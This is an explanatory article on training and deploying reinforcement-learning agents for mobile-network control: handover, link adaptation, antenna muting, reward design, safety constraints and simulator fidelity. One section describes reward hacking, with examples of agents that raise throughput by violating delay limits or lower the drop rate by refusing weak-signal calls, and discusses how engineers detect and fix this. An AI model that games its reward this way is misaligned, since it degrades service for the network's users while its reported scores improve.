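# Deploying learning agents on live telecom networks

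## How a mobile network is controlled and what a learning agent does in it

A mobile network carries calls and data between phones and the rest of the world, by radio for the last stretch and by cable for most of the remaining distance. Its operator must continually set many parameters, such as how fast to send to each phone, which transmitter should serve it, and where each antenna points. Engineers have long set these by hand or written rules for software to apply. A policy is a rule that maps what a program observes to an action, and the settings and rules already in force are the operator's baseline policy. Operators and equipment makers are starting to use learned policies, which a computer derives from data or trial and error. A program that observes the network and acts by a learned policy is called an agent.

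Operators automate partly because a network has so many settings to adjust. ETN's *Nokia ja Ericsson tiivistävät yhteistyötä autonomisissa verkoissa* reports an example from Jenny Lindqvist of the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson. In a full stadium of 75,000 people, she said, about 8,000 parameters need adjusting some 1,200 times a minute, which would occupy roughly a hundred people without automation. Ericsson sells the automation, so her example is best taken as an illustration of scale.

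### The path of one phone's data

A phone streaming a video on a bus is served by a cell, the area and frequency band that one transmitter of a base station covers. A base station usually runs several cells. The phone sends its request by radio to the base station, where a distributed unit does the fast work of coding and scheduling and a central unit handles slower tasks such as setting up the connection. Base stations and their controllers make up the radio access network (RAN). The request then travels by cable to the core network, which checks the subscription, tracks the phone as it moves and passes the data to the internet. The video returns by the same route. A management system configures the RAN and the core network and collects their statistics.

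Most problems occur on the radio hop, because phones share it and its quality changes as they move. Operators judge the hop by performance indicators, and most of what follows needs only five of them.

Signal strength, or RSRP (reference signal received power), is the average power at which the phone receives known signals from a cell. Its unit is the dBm, on a logarithmic scale where ten steps mean a factor of ten: −80 dBm is strong, −120 dBm is close to the edge of service. Signal quality, or RSRQ (reference signal received quality), compares that power with everything the phone receives in the same band:

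RSRQ = N × RSRP / RSSI

Here RSSI is the total received power, including the cell's own traffic, neighbouring cells and noise, and N is the number of frequency blocks over which the phone measures it. In an idealized 4G cell with one antenna port and no neighbours, RSRQ is about −3 dB when the cell is empty and about −11 dB when it is full. A fall in RSRQ may therefore be caused by interference from neighbouring cells or just by more traffic in the cell itself.

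Throughput is the number of bits delivered per second. The share of radio resources used is the fraction of the cell's time-and-frequency blocks that carry traffic. Dropped connections are those that end unintentionally. These indicators don't always improve or worsen together. For example, a phone with an excellent signal in a crowded cell can have very low throughput.

### Four decisions about the radio

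Link adaptation chooses how densely to code data for the current radio conditions, about every millisecond. The phone reports an estimate of channel quality, and the base station picks how many bits each radio symbol carries and how many of those are redundancy for correcting errors. For example, suppose a setting packs 4.5 useful bits into a symbol and fails 10% of the time. It would deliver about 4.05 bits per symbol on average. A setting with 5 bits and 30% failures would deliver 3.5, and each failure would add delay because the base station has to send the data again. A setting with 3 bits and 1% failures would deliver 2.97. The usual baseline policy targets a fixed failure rate, often 10%, and makes small adjustments to its channel estimate, up after a success and down after a failure.

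Handover moves a phone's connection from one cell to another. In a common form of the rule, the phone reports a neighbouring cell when

Mₙ + Oₙ > Mₛ + H

has held for a set time. Mₙ and Mₛ are the signal strengths of the neighbour and the serving cell, H is a safety margin, and Oₙ is an offset that the operator can set for each neighbour. If the margin is too small, phones bounce between cells. If it is too large, a phone on a moving bus may hold on to the old cell until the connection drops.

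Load balancing often uses the same rule. Raising Oₙ moves phones near the border to the neighbour while its signal is still weaker than the old cell's, which gives them a weaker signal but a larger share of the cell's capacity. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a border phone could receive 60 Mbit/s alone on the old cell and 45 Mbit/s alone on the neighbour. If active phones share each cell equally, it gets 1.5 Mbit/s as one of 40 on the old cell and about 4.1 Mbit/s as one of 11 on the neighbour.

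Antenna tilt is the vertical angle of an antenna. It sets how far a cell reaches and how much it interferes with neighbouring cells. On flat ground, the centre of the beam from an antenna at height h, tilted down by θ, lands at a distance of h / tan θ. For example, the beam from an antenna 30 metres up lands about 285 metres away at a tilt of 6° and about 429 metres away at 4°. In January 2026, Winter Storm Fern cut power to more than a million people. When a T-Mobile US site went down, the company's software tilted a nearby antenna upwards to pick up the lost traffic, according to Fierce Network's *MWC 2026* (2026).

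### Who can act, and how fast

These decisions are made at very different speeds, and the speed largely determines where an agent can run. Open RAN is an architecture that standardizes the interfaces between the parts of the RAN, so that an operator can buy the parts from different suppliers. It adds two versions of a RAN controller, a platform that hosts control programs. The faster version hosts xApps, which act within about a second. The slower one is part of the operator's management system and hosts rApps, which usually act at intervals of minutes to hours, according to RCR Wireless' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025).

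The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts connect. The E2 interface links the fast controller to the base stations. O1 carries measurements and configuration for the management system, and A1 carries guidance from the slow controller to the fast one.

| Decision | Where the program runs | Typical interval | What one wrong choice affects |
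|---|---|---|---|
| Link adaptation | Inside the base station | About 1 millisecond | One transmission, which the base station repeats |
| Handover of one phone | Base station, sometimes steered by an xApp | Up to about a second | One connection |
| Load-balancing offsets | rApp, or a faster xApp | Seconds to hours | All phones near a cell border, until the next change |
| Antenna tilt | rApp or a configuration change | Minutes to days | Coverage of a cell and its neighbours |

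A message to an outside controller and back takes longer than a millisecond, so learned link adaptation has to run in the base station, normally in the manufacturer's own software. The Bahraini operator Batelco plans to trial such a program from Ericsson, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026). More companies can write rApps. AT&T put a third-party rApp on its live network in July 2025, and Verizon has written its own.

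### Reinforcement learning, by way of load balancing

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy from the consequences of its actions. For example, the agent could be an rApp that sets the handover offset between two neighbouring cells every 15 minutes. The figures in this example are invented.

The state is the condition of the network that matters for the decision: how full each cell is, how many phones are near the border, which offset is in force, the time of day. The action is to lower the offset by a decibel, leave it or raise it. The reward is a number that scores what happened in the next 15 minutes, here the average user's throughput in Mbit/s minus a penalty for dropped connections. The policy gives a probability to each action in each state. Lu and colleagues state the aim formally: find the policy that maximizes the expected value of

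r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The discount factor γ can change which action the agent should choose. Suppose leaving the offset alone earns 10 in every interval. Raising it earns only 8 in the first interval, because the sudden handovers interrupt people, and 11 in every interval after that. With γ = 0.9, leaving it alone is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 and raising it is worth 8 + 0.9 × 110 = 107, so the agent should raise it. With γ = 0.5, the values are 20 and 19, so the agent should leave it alone. The two actions are worth the same at γ = 2/3. If an engineer sets γ too low, the agent will never accept a short disturbance for a lasting gain, and its behaviour won't look like a software fault.

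The agent doesn't know these values at the outset. In Q-learning, one of the oldest methods that Lu and colleagues review, it keeps an estimate Q for each pair of state and action and corrects it after every step:

Q ← Q + α (r + γ max Q′ − Q)

Here α is the learning rate and max Q′ is the best estimate in the next state. Suppose the agent starts with Q = 100 for raising the offset, tries it, receives a reward of 8 and arrives in a state where the best estimate is 110. With γ = 0.9 the target is 107, and with α = 0.1 the estimate moves to 100.7. It takes many such steps to get near 107. A real mobile network has far too many states for a table, so current agents replace the table with a neural network, which applies what it learned in one state to similar ones. The proof that the estimates converge no longer applies without the table.

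Cells also affect each other. Ericsson's 2022 overview, *Bringing reinforcement learning solutions to action in telecom networks*, names this interdependence as a main reason why such parameters are hard to tune. With three possible actions in each of ten neighbouring cells, there are 59,049 combinations. Giving each cell its own agent leaves each agent with only three actions to choose from, but creates a new difficulty because each agent's environment changes as the other agents learn.

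The textbook method also assumes that the agent sees the full state, but in a network the state is only partially observable. Lu and colleagues point out that measurements reach a RAN controller only after sampling, averaging and transport. If a cell runs at 43% of capacity for 13 minutes and then at 95% for two because a match has ended, the agent reads an average of 50% and may send the cell more phones. The common remedy is to give the policy a history of observations, from which it can infer some of what it can't see, but a history of averages still won't reveal a surge that has only just begun.

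### The price of exploration

An agent learns the value of an action by trying it. If it always takes the action that currently looks best, it may never find out that another is better. Learning methods therefore add exploration, which means deliberately choosing actions whose outcome is uncertain. In a simple version, the agent picks a random action in a small fraction of cases.

Exploration in a simulator only uses computing time, but on a live network it can disrupt other people's service. Suppose an operator with 1,000 cells lets an agent make 96 decisions a day in each and explore in 5% of them, which gives 4,800 random actions a day. If one in 40 of these badly hurts service for 200 connected people until the next decision 15 minutes later, the result is 120 bad episodes and 6,000 person-hours of poor service a day. Someone affected may be making an emergency call. These figures are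 again illustrative, and the harm per action is the one an operator would know least about in advance.

An agent on a live network also cannot replay the same evening with a different offset, as it could in a simulator, and an experiment in one cell disturbs the measurements in neighbouring cells. How much this matters depends on the decision. A wrong guess in link adaptation causes a retransmission a few milliseconds later, and the existing rule already probes the channel by small steps up and down. A wrong antenna tilt can leave a street without coverage until someone notices. The case for learning directly on live users is therefore much weaker for tilt than for link adaptation, even though the mathematics is the same.

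The industry has mostly avoided letting agents explore on live networks. In 2022 Ericsson reported that one deployment raised downlink throughput (the data rate from network to phone) by 12% and that another, at a different operator, cut transmission power by 20%. In both cases engineers trained the agent in simulators and emulators, then transferred the finished policy to the live network. These are the vendor's own figures for unnamed customers, and Ericsson's overview does not explain how the company measured them.

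### Four kinds of system that companies call AI

Press releases use the one word for systems that differ a good deal in what they can do to a network.

A trained predictor estimates a quantity, such as the traffic in a cell over the next hour, and a person or a hand-written rule then determines the action. Verizon's energy-saving software from Samsung may work this way. According to Converge Digest's *Verizon deploys AI-driven Open RAN with Samsung and Qualcomm*, the software identifies traffic patterns and adjusts the network to them, cutting power use by 15% on average and by up to 35% in a sector. It is unclear from the article whether a rule or a learned policy makes the adjustment.

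A fixed learned policy chooses the action itself, but its parameters do not change while it is in service. It still responds to changing conditions because they change its inputs. Ericsson's two 2022 deployments fit this description, as far as the company described them. Engineers can test such a policy before launch and know that the same policy is still running a month later. However, it can become outdated as new buildings, phones and commuting patterns change the conditions it was trained for.

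A policy that keeps learning in service updates its parameters from the results of its own actions. Ericsson argued for this in its overview because radio conditions can shift within seconds and complete retraining is often impractical for so many radio units. The drawback is that test results apply only to the version of the policy that was tested. Product announcements seldom make clear whether a policy keeps learning in service. They often use the term "closed-loop", which means only that the system measures, acts and measures again without waiting for an engineer. A fixed policy can also do this.

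A language-model agent works with text, using the same sort of model as a chatbot. It can read alarms and manuals, take instructions in ordinary language and call other programs. Vivo Brazil, a mobile operator with about 103 million connections, was testing one in early 2026. Staff type a request and the system turns it into instructions for the network, according to TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson's Agentic rApp as a Service to the test*. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian is another agent of this kind. Such an agent may start an rApp containing a fixed policy that reads a traffic forecast, so a single product can combine several of the four kinds.

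It helps an operator weighing an offer to ask whether the software changes a live network parameter without a person's approval, and whether the software's own parameters can change after the acceptance test, because neither is clear from the label "AI-native".

### How far deployment has gone

The platforms are spreading quickly among large operators. Verizon announced in February 2025 that it was running a RAN controller with software from several suppliers in its commercial network. In the first week of November 2026, with about eight weeks of the year left, Verizon and Ericsson announced that Verizon would deploy Ericsson's controller nationwide "this year". They reported that a program that reshapes the coverage of multi-element antennas raised downlink throughput by up to 8.9% and uplink throughput by up to 8%. These are best-case figures, and the announcement gives no comparison from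 which to work out the gain for an average cell.

An operator can roll out a controller nationwide without using learned control nationwide. Two of the rApps that Verizon plans to test and deploy diagnose problems by detecting anomalies and explaining their causes, but don't control the network. Another, which Verizon wrote itself and already runs, moves home-broadband devices from 4G to 5G without manual work on failed handovers, but the companies don't describe it as learned.

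Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* cites T-Mobile US's technology chief, John Saw, as saying that the company's automated system made around 30,000 antenna changes during Winter Storm Fern. T-Mobile credits the software with keeping sites running for more than 250,000 additional minutes, partly by saving battery power. The company calls the system a self-organizing network, an older term that covers hand-written rules as well as learned policies, so the storm is good evidence that automatic control works at scale but weak evidence about learned control. Ericsson's count of more than 100 million AI inferences a day across 11 million cells, reported in TelecomLead's *MWC 2026* (2026), is also weak evidence about learned control, because an inference is one output of a model and need not change anything in the network.

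TM Forum is an association of operators and their suppliers. Its *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) sorts networks into six levels according to who does each part of the work.

| Task | Level 0: manual | Level 1: assisted | Level 2: partial | Level 3: conditional | Level 4: high | Level 5: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | People | Both | System | System | System | System |
| Awareness | People | Both | Both | System | System | System |
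| Analysis | People | People | Both | Both | System | System |
| Decision | People | People | People | Both | System | System |
| Intent and experience | People | People | People | People | Both | System |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most here, because people stop sharing in decisions and only help set the goals. An assessor scores a particular task in a particular part of the network, such as fault management in the RAN, and up to Level 4 the levels apply only to selected scenarios. An operator can therefore hold a Level 4 certificate for one task while its staff do most others by hand. Fierce Network's *T-Mobile claims Level 4.5 autonomy with new AI-powered Dynamic CX* reports that T-Mobile's network chief claimed "level 4.5" for a system that prepares the network for large crowds, but the scale has no such level.

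Estimates of which level operators have reached differ widely. TM Forum surveyed 125 people at 80 companies for its March 2026 report, and 21% placed their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. In a survey of this size, that rise is not evidence of movement either way. TM Forum put most operators between Levels 2 and 3. Accenture, a consultancy, found 79% still at Level 0 or 1, according to Fierce Network. In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, 6% of operators reported being at Level 4. Part of the gap must come from how the levels are measured, since TM Forum itself found its assessment tool too subjective and is revising it.

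The obstacles respondents named are more informative than the levels they gave themselves. In TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, an excerpt from the same survey, 60% called automation across different parts of the network very challenging and 61% said the same of data quality, while 33% thought the key technologies were too immature. These answers suggest that operators worry less about the learning methods than about the measurements those methods would use.

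## Choosing the decision to hand over and the reward

Before training an agent, the operator has to choose which decision to hand over and how to calculate the reward, the number that scores the results. Handing over the wrong decision exposes too many people to the agent's mistakes. A badly chosen reward is worse in one respect, because better training then makes the agent behave worse.

### Five questions about the decision

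The operator should know how often the network makes the decision, how many users one error reaches, how soon the error shows in the measurements, whether anyone can undo it, and which existing rule could take over. The table gives typical answers for four decisions.

| | Link adaptation | Handover settings | Antenna tilt | Switching off antennas or cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often? | Every transmission slot, often 0.5 ms | Seconds to hours | Minutes to days | Under a millisecond for a short sleep, hours for a whole cell |
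| Whom does one error reach? | One phone | Phones near one cell border | Everyone in the cell and some users next door | Everyone in the cell, and neighbours that take over its traffic |
| How soon does it show? | Within milliseconds | After one or more reporting periods, often 15 minutes each | Hours to days, as phones without coverage send no reports | Seconds for connected phones, much later for those that cannot connect |
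| Can the operator undo it? | Yes, by sending the data again | The setting yes, dropped calls no | The angle yes, dropped calls no | Antennas wake quickly, a whole cell more slowly |
| What is the fallback? | The usual rule with a fixed failure target | The previous margins and offsets | The angle the engineers planned | Leave everything on |

Fast decisions also give an agent far more experience than slow ones. *LOLLA* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a link-adaptation agent in a simulator for 4 million decisions. At one decision every 0.5 ms, a single phone sending continuously would supply that many in 33 minutes. A cell whose settings change every 15 minutes would take 114 years to supply them. Agents that make slow decisions therefore depend on simulators, old records or many cells at once. Errors in slow decisions also usually affect the most people.

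A fallback is most useful if the engineers build the agent around it. In the ordinary method, the base station measures the signal-to-noise ratio, adds a correction and looks up the data rate in a table. Wang and colleagues' agent chooses only the correction, so setting it to zero gives the table's uncorrected rate. They compared it with an agent that picks one of 28 data rates directly. In conditions like those in training, the two agents' throughputs differed by at most 3%. They then tested both on a simulated channel with a clear line of sight, which was not in either agent's training. The correcting agent failed in 27.0% of transmissions, against a target of 9.1%, but still delivered 165 Mbit/s. The direct agent failed in 52.7% and delivered 112 Mbit/s, less than the ordinary method's 144. Keeping the table reduced the failures, but only the ordinary method stayed near the target.

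Some fallback rules depend on past results. The ordinary link-adaptation rule adjusts its correction after every success or failure, and the correction would drift if it included results from data rates the agent chose. Wang and colleagues bypass the rule while their agent is in control. An operator who wants to be able to switch back at any moment must also decide what value the rule restarts from.

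By these criteria, link adaptation is the easiest decision to hand over, provided the operator has access to the manufacturer's software. Switching off antennas affects many more people but has an unusually simple fallback, whose only drawback is losing the energy savings. Tilt is a poor first choice because the engineers may not find out for days that they need the fallback.

### How a reward can rise while service gets worse

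An agent learns to increase its reward, which only approximates good service. Reward hacking is behaviour that exploits the difference. The general guide *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward is hackable if optimizing it can lower the true reward, and notes that most practical rewards are hackable to some degree. One of its examples is a network controller that raises throughput by violating delay limits.

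The fault may also lie in the training environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards, which engineers must rewrite, from loopholes in the environment, which they must close, though it says the boundary is fuzzy. For example, an agent rewarded for a low share of dropped calls could do well by refusing calls from phones with weak signals. Engineers would fix this by changing the reward to count refused calls too. But if the simulator deletes phones that lose coverage, an agent could benefit from losing them under almost any reward, so engineers would need to fix the simulator.

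Even an accurate measurement can make the wrong setting look better. Suppose a cell has ten users and the agent can choose between two settings.

| | Nine users get | The tenth gets | Mean | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 20 Mbit/s each | 2 Mbit/s | 18.2 | 27.65 |
| Setting B | 18 Mbit/s each | 8 Mbit/s | 17.0 | 28.09 |

An agent rewarded for mean throughput chooses A, and one rewarded for the sum of the natural logarithms of users' rates chooses B. Engineers call the second objective proportional fairness. Changes in this sum depend on the proportional change in each user's rate. Moving from A to B quadruples the tenth user's rate, which adds ln 4 = 1.39, while the other nine users lose 10% each, which subtracts 0.95 in total.

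The sum of logarithms still does not guarantee the tenth user adequate service. With 14 well-served users instead of nine, the loss grows to 1.48 and the sum is also higher for A. In a crowded cell, a small gain for everyone else can outweigh very poor service for one person.

Both rewards can also rise when a user loses the connection. If the tenth user is disconnected under setting A, the mean for the remaining nine rises to 20. The sum of logarithms falls in that case, but it would rise if the lost user had been getting 0.5 Mbit/s, because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. With the same rates in kbit/s, the sum would fall. The calculation therefore has to keep the number of users fixed and use an agreed low value for anyone who is disconnected.

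Averaging over time also hides gaps in service. A user who gets 10 Mbit/s all hour and a user who gets 60 Mbit/s for ten minutes and nothing for fifty have the same hourly average. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) penalizes bunched service by computing proportional fairness over shorter windows.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging measures of actual task performance separately from the reward. For a mobile network, these could include the throughput of the worst-served 5% of users, failed connection attempts and the number of handovers. For example, handovers rose under CaRL, a policy trained on an operator's records. The clearest sign of a faulty reward is that it rises while one of these measures worsens.

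### Putting limits beside the reward

The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for bad service from the reward. Someone then has to guess the size of the penalty, and a wrong guess can be hard to notice from throughput alone. When Wang and colleagues fixed the penalty for a failed transmission at 0.25, their agent delivered 262 Mbit/s but failed in 11.7% of transmissions, above the 9.1% limit. With a penalty that adjusted automatically, the agent delivered 254 Mbit/s and failed in 9.0%.

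A constrained Markov decision process states the limits separately. A Markov decision process is the formal name for the arrangement of states, actions and rewards described earlier, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs, such as 1 for each failed transmission and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the policy π that maximizes J(π), the expected discounted sum of rewards introduced earlier, while every expected cost stays within its limit:

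Cᵢ(π) = E[cᵢ,₀ + γcᵢ,₁ + γ²cᵢ,₂ + …] ≤ dᵢ

The discount factor γ also affects the limits. If an operator wants an average cost of at most 0.02 per interval and uses γ = 0.9, the limit on the discounted sum is 0.02 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2.

Learning methods usually turn this into a single objective, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σᵢ λᵢ (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

Each multiplier λᵢ acts as a price for the cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current prices and correcting the prices:

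λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ))

The step size η sets how quickly a constraint's penalty weight changes. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. In one of Wang and colleagues' training runs, η was 0.08 and the limit on the failure rate was 9.1%. A batch with 20% failures would raise the weight by about 0.009, and a batch with 5% failures would lower it by about 0.003. Over the run, the weight climbed from 1.0 to about 4.6 and the failure rate settled at 9.4%.

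Lu and colleagues caution that Lagrangian methods guarantee the limits only on average and only once training has converged. Policies produced before then can violate the limits, which is another reason to keep early training off the live network.

### What an average limit leaves unprotected

Suppose an operator limits dropped calls to 1% on average over the day, with equally many calls each hour. A policy that drops 0.5% of calls in 23 hours and 12.5% in the remaining one satisfies the limit exactly. The same is true across people. If 1,000 users make ten calls each, 1% is 100 dropped calls, and ten unlucky users could lose every call they make. (These figures are again illustrative.)

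An optimizing agent can produce such patterns because it gains most by using up the allowance where each violation earns the most reward. Wang and colleagues observed this with a 5% limit on failed transmissions. The ordinary rule failed about 5% of the time at every signal quality. The agent failed only 1–2% of the time at medium quality (3 to 13 dB) and about 10% at the highest (23 to 25 dB), where choosing a higher data rate gains most. The unevenness did little harm because the extra failures fell on phones with excellent signals, and throughput at each signal quality was similar to the ordinary rule's. With a different reward, the failures could fall on the people with the worst service.

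A limit on average service over time can still allow temporary violations. In a simulation for *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Sleep Control in Mobile Networks*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2026), from Linköping University and Ericsson, trained an agent to put four radio units to sleep for between 71 microseconds and one second at a time. Waking a unit takes half as long as the sleep, or half a second after the longest one. The researchers set limits on the long-run averages of lost data packets and throughput, and gave the agent a running record of how far service had fallen short. The agent with the most detailed record saved the most energy, partly by allowing temporary violations in difficult conditions. That correctly solves the problem as stated, but an operator might well want the strictest protection in those conditions.

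Chance can also make the damage vary between runs. In a small example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), the best policy under a limit on average damage chose between its actions at random, and the damage varied widely. A policy designed for a guaranteed limit of 5 caused damage of exactly 5 in every run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety by the average limit and states that single runs may exceed it.

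*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven definitions of a safety limit. Some are stricter than an average limit, including limits that must hold at every step and limits that must hold with probability 1. The survey also uses an inequality that helps in setting an average limit. It states that the chance of at least one bad interval is no greater than the expected number of bad intervals. An agent that acts every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day. If 1% of intervals may be bad, the expected number is 0.96 a day, which allows a bad interval on nearly every day. To ensure that at least 95% of days have none, the operator would have to limit the expected number to 0.05 a day, or one interval in 1,920. Checking such a limit would take months of data from one cell.

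The operator can also set separate limits for the busiest hour and for users at the edge of the cell, so that good results elsewhere can't compensate for bad ones there. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* sets budgets for energy and handovers that must hold in every run. Its Lyapunov method adjusts the weight on staying within budget after every time slot, while the Lagrangian method does so only at the end of an episode. For a limit that the network must never break, the operator needs a separate check on each action before it takes effect.

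### A complete example: switching off antennas

Energy saving needs such limits because the policy that uses the least energy switches everything off. *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO* (2026) sets constraints on delay and breaches of service agreements, and also penalizes the agent for switching too often. In *Energy-Efficient Antenna Muting in Massive MIMO Networks Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kouvatseas and Dang (2026) use a simpler formulation in which poor service only reduces the reward. They tested the agent only in simulation.

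The antenna is a 5G panel with 64 transmit-receive chains, the electronics that drive its elements. With fewer active chains the panel uses less power but focuses its beams less well. The state consists of the number of connected phones, their distribution over ten distance ranges, the share of radio resources used, and the time of day and week. Every 15 minutes the agent chooses 8, 16, 32 or 64 chains. Its reward is

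r = H (1 − Δ)² − 0.15 (a / 64)²

where a is the number of active chains and Δ is the fraction of the cell's throughput lost compared with 64 chains. H is 1 in busy intervals and 0 in very quiet ones.

The weight of 0.15 sets how much service the agent should give up to save energy. Going from 64 chains to 32 improves the energy term by 0.1125, which offsets a throughput loss of up to about 5.8%. Going from 64 to 8 offsets a loss of up to about 7.7%. The squared service term penalizes initial losses more than later ones, since the first ten percentage points of loss reduce it by 0.19 and the next ten by 0.17. Kouvatseas and Dang incorrectly describe it as mild on small losses and severe on large ones. In very quiet intervals the service term vanishes, so 8 chains always gives the highest reward, even if the one person using the cell loses service.

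The traffic data came from a live commercial 5G network run by an unnamed operator. One month of 15-minute measurements gave the number of phones, their approximate distances and the load. A ray-tracing program then placed phones at matching distances in models of Munich and Florence. It calculated how radio waves would travel and reflect between the buildings, and used this to compute the throughput for each number of chains. The agent trained on these stored results and was tested on a later part of the month.

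The recorded traffic continues unchanged whatever the agent does, so the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, and the discount factor of 0.95 does not affect which policy is best. On a live network, slower downloads could keep the cell busy into the next interval, but the agent could not have learned this from the recorded traffic.

Kouvatseas and Dang compared two learning methods, DQN and PPO, with two threshold rules in the busy intervals. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network, and PPO adjusts the policy directly in small steps.

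| Method | Energy saved | Throughput kept |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 23.44% | 98.82% |
| PPO | 18.47% | 97.60% |
| Rule with 32 or 64 chains | 8.40% | 97.18% |
| Rule with 8, 16, 32 or 64 chains | 16.24% | 95.67% |

The savings are estimates, not measurements of electricity, and are based on the assumption that energy use is proportional to the number of active chains. They come from one training run and one cell, without interference from neighbouring cells.

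The comparison with the rules is also doubtful. As described, both rules use fewer chains only if the throughput loss is at most 5%. The simpler rule saves half the energy whenever it switches to 32 chains, so an average saving of 8.40% means it did so in about 17% of intervals. If it lost at most 5% in those intervals, it should have kept at least 99.2% of the throughput overall, but the reported figure is 97.18%. The other rule's reported figures are inconsistent in the same way. If that rule worked as described, it would always find the fewest chains that keep the loss within 5%, and DQN could save more energy only by exceeding 5% in some busy intervals, which DQN's average loss of 1.2% would not reveal.

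The averages also hide differences between users. When beams are weaker, phones at the edge of a cell usually lose a larger share of their throughput than phones close to the antenna, but the reward includes only the throughput of the whole cell. The simulator already computes a rate for every phone, so an operator could keep energy as the reward and separately limit the share of phones below a minimum rate, in both quiet and busy intervals.

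## Building a simulator and measuring its gap from the network

Agents that make slow decisions get little experience on a live network, so they usually train in a simulator, a program that computes how a network would respond to each action. The simulation gap consists of the differences between the simulator and the live network that affect how well a policy performs. Every simulator has inaccuracies, but they matter only if they lead the agent to worse decisions.

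### The options and what they cost

A simulator has to represent the radio channel, the users and their traffic, and the software in the base station. The easiest way to represent the channel is with a statistical model, which draws random echoes with realistic strengths and delays. These models usually come from TR 38.901, a report from the standards body 3GPP, and describe types of place, such as a factory hall, rather than specific locations.

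Ray tracing computes the paths that radio waves take through a three-dimensional model of a real site. Most of the studies below use Nvidia's ray tracer, Sionna RT. Emulation runs real base-station software and passes its signals through artificial channels. Colosseum, a shared American research facility, does this with 256 programmable radios. Half serve as the experimenters' base stations and phones, and the other half imitate the channels between them. A radio testbed is a small private network that transmits over the air.

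A digital twin is a simulator fitted to one particular network and updated with its data. It can use any of these methods. Researchers often use the term more loosely, for any ray-traced model of a real place.

| Option | What it represents well | What it tends to miss | Speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical channel model | Typical radio conditions for a type of place | The particular site | Fastest | Little, as it needs no site data |
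| Ray tracing | The site's large buildings and antenna positions | Vehicles, trees, exact materials | Slower, but results can be stored | Maps, antenna records, computing |
| Emulation with real software | Packet handling and processing delays | Whatever the artificial channel and traffic lack | Real time | Radios and servers |
| Radio testbed | Real radio equipment and one real site | Large numbers of users, other sites | Real time, one set-up at a time | Equipment and staff |
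| Digital twin | The network it is fitted to | Whatever the measurements do not reveal | Depends on the method underneath | Continual measurement and refitting |

The options can be combined. *A Ray-Traced Digital Twin for 5G NR Positioning with OpenAirInterface* (Chaharbaghi, Kaltenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes feeding ray-traced channels into unmodified OpenAirInterface, an open-source version of base-station software. The resulting twin of a testbed at the French research centre EURECOM located phones to within metres, consistent with the accuracy reported for the physical site. The researchers also tried antenna layouts that the testbed does not have. Placing the antennas at different heights cut the typical height error in the twin by three quarters, but the twin's agreement with the testbed on the existing layout is only indirect evidence that the real site would improve as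 much.

Real base-station software runs in real time, so it suits fast decisions best. For an agent that acts every 15 minutes, a hundred emulators running in parallel would need more than a year to supply the 4 million decisions that Wang and colleagues used in training. Simplified software runs faster, but *MORPH* (2026) warns that custom simulators often leave out retransmissions, signalling overhead and processing delays. *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026), which presents a rival twin built on Colosseum, makes a similar criticism of simulation-only twins and adds that researchers have seldom tested them against real networks.

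### Errors in the radio channel

In *On the Limitations of Ray-Tracing for Learning-Based RF Tasks in Urban Environments*, Manukyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2025) compared a ray-traced model of central Rome with signals measured at 1,664 positions. For each of six base stations, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the simulator ranks the positions correctly from strongest to weakest signal and about 0 if its ranking is no better than chance. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.54 before tuning and from 0.26 to 0.74 afterward. Five of the six were 0.35 or lower after tuning, even though the researchers tuned and tested the model on the same measurements.

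These results depended heavily on the height and direction of the antennas, but not on the number of reflections in the calculation. The researchers also could not find the base stations at their recorded locations in aerial photographs and had to move them by hand. An operator should have better data on its own antennas. It would also want a better city model, since this one gave most buildings a height of 10 metres and treated everything as concrete.

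Calibration adjusts a simulator's unknown parameters until its outputs match measurements. *How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks* (Ruah, Sifaou et al., 2025) describes the usual method for ray tracing. The operator sets up a few test transmitters and receivers and records the channels H between them. A program then looks for the material parameters ρ that bring the simulated channels Ĥ(ρ) closest to H, for example by minimizing the average of |H − Ĥ(ρ)|². Some ray tracers can compute how the error changes with each parameter, so the program can improve all the parameters in small steps.

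*Site-Specific RIS Deployment in Cellular Networks via Calibrated Ray Tracing* (2025) calibrated its model over a city area of about 0.8 square kilometres, reducing the mean error in signal strength from −5.69 to −0.32 dB and its standard deviation from 5.71 to 2.57 dB. These figures exclude outliers, and the 70 regions compared lay inside the calibrated area. The results therefore show that the model fits that area, which is weaker evidence of its accuracy than a correct prediction elsewhere would be.

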